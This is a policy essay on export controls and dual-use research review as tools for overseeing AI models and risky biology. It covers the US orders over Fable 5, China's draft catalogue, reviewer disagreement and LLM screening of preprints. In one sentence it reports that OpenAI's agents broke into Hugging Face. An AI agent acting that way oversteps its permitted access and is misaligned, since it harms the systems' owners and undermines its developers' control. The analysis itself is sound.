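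Even if both provisions apply, the department can only regulate exports and similar transfers. On the narrow reading, a company exports a model only when it transfers the weights, source code or other underlying technology. A user who sends a prompt to a server in the United States and gets an answer receives none of these. Several precedents support this reading:

- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export.
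- In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release.
- In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote use. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought the department lacked this power.

On the broad reading, access to a model can be as valuable as possessing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the department will rely on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the essay notes that the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code, the form of software that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with difficulty. If object code isn't controlled technology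 despite that possibility, it is hard to argue that a chatbot's answers count as a model because they can be used for distillation.

Rozenshtein raises a third possibility, that particular answers from a model could be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, which could include instructions for using controlled attack software. This theory fits the danger better than the others, but the letter named two models and did not identify any forbidden answers.

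Three cases show how the readings differ. An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa copies the weights. A customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 for working attack code and gets it. Another customer in Toronto asks for a soup recipe. On the narrow reading, only the engineer's case involves an export. Under Rozenshtein's theory, providing the attack code is also an export if the law already controls that kind of information. The June order required a licence for all three.

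The narrow reading seems to fit the existing rules better, but it leaves a gap, because a hosted model can help a foreign attacker even if no one transfers its weights. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes export controls as a system for controlling things that now has to deal with capabilities.

An American company with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23. The department withdrew the order a week later, and the courts do not seem to have ruled on the question. Mayer Brown suggests the department could next publish a temporary list entry with technical parameters, so all developers would know which models it was worried about.

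### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the catalogue is separate from China's dual-use control system. The catalogue also serves economic purposes. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as a list of technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

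The draft would control exports based on ability, training data, size and ranking. It would prohibit the export of certain technologies for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it would also require a licence for models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The ranking test would adjust automatically as models improve, but a developer could need a licence one month and not the next because competitors had released higher-ranked models.

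China's draft controls define export narrowly. RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) reports that installing a covered model overseas would count as an export, but offering access through websites, apps and APIs would not.

| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Closed weights above a compute threshold | Two named models | 23 AI technologies |
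| Foreign use through a website or API | No new restriction | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Published weights | Exempt | Neither model's weights were public | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing for other open-source exports |
| Status | Unenforced | Withdrawn | Draft, but exporters must already register |

The exemption lets Chinese companies keep selling their services abroad. It fits less well with the commerce ministry's stated aim of preventing attacks on critical infrastructure, since a foreign attacker could use a Chinese model through its website. The provider could at least monitor the attacker and close the account. The exemption also seems to conflict with the ban on models "provided as services" after training on the state's most sensitive data. The ministry may mean that companies cannot transfer the technology behind such a service.

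### What export control and research review each miss

Export controls can apply to companies like Anthropic that do not depend on federal grants, and violating an export order can bring criminal penalties. The controls also apply to finished products. Lutnick acted three days after the release, by which time a research committee would normally have finished its work. Export law has no general exemption for work done entirely on a computer.

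But export control is a poor defense against misuse at home. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security staff lost access. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticized the order, adds that an American could have passed the model's answers to anyone abroad. Unlike biosecurity review, export control also does not address accidents during development, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

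Export officials sometimes weigh benefits, as they did in 2025 for open models as a group, but nothing in the published accounts of the June letter suggests that anyone weighed Fable 5's value to its users before the shutdown. A DURC committee would have had to consider the benefits and look for precautions that let the work continue. Anthropic and the government agreed on something much like a risk mitigation plan, with a better filter and regular reporting, only after the model had gone offline.

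Publication is the largest gap. Neither the 2026 research policy nor the 2025 export rule would prohibit an American university from posting the weights of a virus-design model online. But a company that kept the same weights private and sold access to foreign scientists could receive a letter like Anthropic's.

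## Who classifies, and how reliably

The first to classify a biology project is usually the scientist who wants to carry it out, and the first to classify an AI model is usually the company that wants to sell it. Others may check the classification later, but many of them see only the cases that somebody has already marked as worrying.

### Six kinds of judge

| Who judges | What they know best | What they gain by finding no concern | What a missed danger costs them |
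|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The experiment | A grant and a paper, without delay | Up to five years without federal life sciences money |
| Institutional committee | The laboratory and its staff | Grant income and peace with colleagues | The institution can lose funding too |
| Funder | Many proposals in one field | A productive program | Public criticism |
| Journal | The finished results | An important paper | Embarrassment, but no set penalty |
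| Developer | The model and its test results | Earlier sales | Reputation, lawsuits, perhaps a government order |
| Government body | Attackers and secret intelligence | Little | Blame |

Patterson (2012) pointed out in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a talk to NIH's advisers, that scientists' usual training does not cover thinking about misuse, so investigators may never have learned to do it. She called DURC decisions "more of a judgment call" than reviews of research on animals or human subjects.

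A university committee can question the investigator, but its expertise depends on the university. MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, told the White House that some institutions have whole departments for this work and others have one person. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 520 people in the US, mostly biosafety professionals. Of the 295 who described how they divided their time, 205 spent most or all of it on biosafety, which is mainly about accidents, and only 17 on biosecurity, which includes misuse.

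A government body can get information that a university cannot. Under the 2026 policy, the national review body must include specialists in law enforcement and national security, and intelligence agencies can share information with it. Its members also have less to gain from any particular grant than a university's reviewers do. But the public is more likely to blame them for an outbreak than for a vaccine that nobody developed, so they may lean toward refusing proposals.

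Pressure can also push reviewers toward allowing publication. After the US biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) voted 12 to 6 for publishing Ron Fouchier's H5N1 paper, a board member complained in a leaked letter that the process had been more about "how to get us out of this difficult situation" than about risks and benefits. Rappert (2014) quotes the letter in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

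### How little reviewers have found

Rappert also collected figures on how often journals and funders found anything worrying. The last row of the table comes from ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, which lists every project the US health department reviewed under its 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens.

| Reviewer | Examined | Singled out | Refused over security or safety |
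|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 |
| US health department, since 2017 | Not given | 4 | 2, at least in part |

One of the two publishers singled out about one manuscript in 5,300, and the other about one in 2,600. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, turned down its two later applications, but did so because of their scientific quality. The health department accepted two projects with changes and would not fund the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two.

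Low numbers could mean that dangerous research is rare or that reviewers miss it. Rappert gives several reasons to suspect that reviewers miss some. They look at one paper or proposal at a time, although a worrying ability may emerge from a long series of studies. They tend to assume that research will bring benefits but ask for evidence of the risks. And since few organizations publish their decisions, nobody can learn much from past cases.

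Some concerns may never reach a formal review because scientists deal with them privately. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six respondents had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 percent of those invited completed the survey, and people who worried about the subject were probably more likely to answer.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) also found gaps in the 2017 policy that might let some enhanced-pathogen research escape the health department's review. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes the report's conclusion that the framework "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO wanted the department to set a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and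 to tell the public more about the project reviewers and their expertise.

Even the people closest to the research are not always sure whether the DURC policy covers it. In the 2024 survey, 126 of the 520 respondents said their workplace did such research, and 50 did not know. Institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report it. These institutions may do more of it, or their teams may be better at noticing it.

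### Different reviewers, same project

A more direct way to measure reliability is to give several reviewers the same project. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer did this with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025). They chose four past projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. One used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, and another engineered bacteria to make the drug psilocybin. Participants read a short file on each project, answered questions adapted from the government's DURC guide, and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

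Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each of the four projects. For two projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible scores. The experts' ratings varied about as much as the students' did, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. Working through the official questions did not noticeably change the students' first impressions.

Participants also decided which of eight measures each project needed, from extra training to stopping altogether. Two experts who had read the same file agreed on about 60 percent of the measures. This is worse than it sounds. On average, the experts endorsed 2.43 of the eight, or about 30 percent, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree

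0.3² + 0.7² = 58 percent

of the time.

Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. If they were typical of experts in general, a committee of five would have a

(1 − 2/8)⁵ ≈ 24 percent

chance of including nobody who held that view. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51 percent. A committee would need 23 members to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such person.

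Real committees probably do better than these figures suggest, because members can discuss a project and question the investigator. Greene and colleagues chose arguable cases, none of which would have needed a formal review under the official policies. The study therefore shows how much reviewers disagree about borderline projects, not clear ones. But the 2026 policy has no agent list to exclude borderline projects early, so committees may now see more of them.

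Some disagreement comes from the wording of the rules. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analyzed a two-day workshop in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, administrators and researchers discussed the 2024 policy before it was due to take effect. One participant worried that two institutions would read the "same set of rules" very differently. Another feared having to review every project that changed the host range of *E. coli*, which researchers on that campus did "all the time". Ordinary *E. coli* was not on the policy's agent list, so even a professional could misread which projects were covered.

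Most participants supported the policy's aims. They asked for real cases with an explanation of what had caused concern in each. One suggested that officials define words such as "likely" by levels of confidence, as intelligence analysts do. Another predicted that investigators would become "wordsmiths" who described their projects to avoid review. The participants had not yet applied the policy, so the study is better evidence of how they understood it than of how often they would have made mistakes.

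### A language model as the reviewer

Software can at least apply the same instructions to every paper. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, using papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post their work before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms, and kept the 2,361 that matched. They then gave the 1,000 most recent to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model.

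The model scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine were for DURC, three were for enhanced pandemic pathogens, and Sharma and colleagues devised the other five to detect sensitive technical details. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if it averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2 percent), including 114 (11.4 percent) on at least one DURC criterion. If the other papers that passed the keyword search were similar, about 270 of the original 52,713 would get a DURC flag, or about one in 200. That is about 13 times the rate at which Nature's editors singled out submissions, but a flag is weaker evidence that results could be misused, because it shows only that an abstract appears to mention sensitive work. Sharma and colleagues did not have experts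 check the flags on a large scale.

The model's scores were not always consistent. Sharma and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and eight criteria reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding. Even high agreement would not prove that the scores were right, since a model can make the same mistake all three times.

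The scores also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the papers an average score of 1.16, while a second language model gave them 0.19, so the second would probably have flagged far fewer. The fourth DURC criterion, which produced the most flags, is labeled "altered host range" in one part of the paper and "enhanced transmissibility" in another.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that biosafety committees use such tools to decide which submissions experts should review first. This seems reasonable, as long as committees do not treat an unflagged project as safe.

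### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a much more accurate screen would mostly produce false alarms if few projects are of concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project in 1,000 is of concern and that a screen is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of project. For 100,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 95 | 5 | 100 |
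| Not of concern | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags, or about 2 percent, would be correct. Putting the flagged projects through a second screen of the same quality would leave about 340 flags, of which 90 would be correct, if the two screens' mistakes were independent. But two reviewers who read the same abstract would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

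A flag should therefore lead to a quick second review rather than a label or a penalty. The 2026 policy gives its review body 90 days to consider each case, which is a long wait for the 98 percent of flagged investigators in this example who have done nothing worrying.

To check cleared projects, the policy also provides for random audits of up to 25 percent of investigators' negative attestations each year. If the attestations were as accurate as the screen in the example, auditors who made no mistakes would still have to read about 23,700 files to find one or two of the five missed projects.

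Random audits are better at discouraging lies. An investigator who knowingly made a false attestation would face up to a one-in-four chance of an audit and could lose years of funding. But an investigator who honestly fails to recognize dangerous research can face the same penalty, which encourages over-reporting. MITRE warned in 2023 that subjective criteria could lead institutions either to miss risky projects or to send every project to the funding agency.

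### The limits of the funding lever

The government can demand these attestations because it funds research, and this funding also gives it some influence over research it does not fund. NSABB (2023) noted that the earlier institutional policy covered privately funded projects at institutions that received federal life sciences money. Under the current policy, as hosted by ASPR, such institutions must report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research to their main federal funder every year. But according to a footnote, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require new legislation.

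Much of biology lies beyond this influence. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* says the government provides less than half of life sciences funding, and cites a drug company that paid for the construction of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. NSABB and GAO both recommended extending oversight to some private research, though the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that the amount of private research is hard to know.

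Funding conditions have even less effect on AI, because the leading developers get most of their money from investors and customers. These developers write their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. The EU requires risk assessments for the largest general-purpose models, but the developers carry those out too.

A developer classifying its own model is in much the same position as an investigator classifying their own research, but with far more money at stake. It can still decide against its own interests, as OpenAI did when it treated its Astra model as possibly Critical. But outsiders seldom see the evidence when a company decides that a model is below a threshold.

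### Checking a developer's low rating

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's rating. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Astra and saw the results as supporting OpenAI's high rating. A low rating is harder to confirm, because a model may fail a test it would pass with better instructions or more time.

Suppose a company rates as low the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon. An outside reviewer agrees, but only because the model is still poor at planning laboratory work. Nobody has properly tested the company's safeguards.

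The company thus seems to have reached the right answer without enough evidence to be confident in it. This matters because a low rating that depends on a model's limits may not hold for the next model. The unpublished examples also suggest that outside reviewers need access to a company's private evidence, since someone who had read only the public documents would probably have overrated the monitoring.

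### Licensing, review, liability and customers

A licensing law would bind developers regardless of who funds them. Biology has precedents. US laboratories must register their select agents even if all their funding is private, and Rappert reports that Denmark has licensed projects with direct weapons potential. Deciding when to refuse a licence is harder. Greene and colleagues describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts from a level of risk so low that virtually everyone would accept it, then requires the precautions needed to reach it. They think the risks of dual-use research are much harder to model than those of a reactor, partly because they depend on what attackers decide to do, which is also true of AI.

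False alarms would be a smaller problem in licensing the most powerful general models than in licensing specialized biological ones. Only a few companies build the general models, so officials could test each one thoroughly. Many university groups build specialized biological models, so a licensing office would need a quick way to exclude the harmless ones.

Outside review can begin without a new law if a developer agrees to it. The iGEM study suggests having several reviewers write down their opinions before discussing them. Greene and colleagues also want reviewers to explain what harm they expect and how it would happen, so that others can see why reviewers disagree. The main weakness of voluntary review is that a company can choose its reviewers and what to show them. A legal right of access would help, as would publishing dissenting opinions.

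Liability would make developers pay for harm their models cause. Its advantage is that the company, which knows the model best, can choose the cheapest effective precautions. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion contributed to a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, it could pay at most 5 percent of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Victims might also struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model.

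A more practical kind of liability would penalize false statements about a model. The 2026 research policy already makes compliance a condition of payment, so an institution that lies about its compliance may face a fraud claim. A similar rule for AI would let a court punish a developer for misreporting a test, even if no one had yet been hurt. It might also make developers publish less, unless the law required them to report their results.

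The government could also influence developers through their customers. Its November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA requires federally funded scientists to buy only from certified suppliers, which gives suppliers a reason to screen orders even if they receive no grants. The government could likewise limit agencies and grant recipients to AI models whose classification outsiders had checked. If a developer sold the same model to everyone, its private customers would benefit from the check too.

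Developers can also verify who their customers are before allowing them to use riskier abilities. A vaccine laboratory could then get help that the developer refuses to anonymous users. Neither approach would do much about models with published weights.
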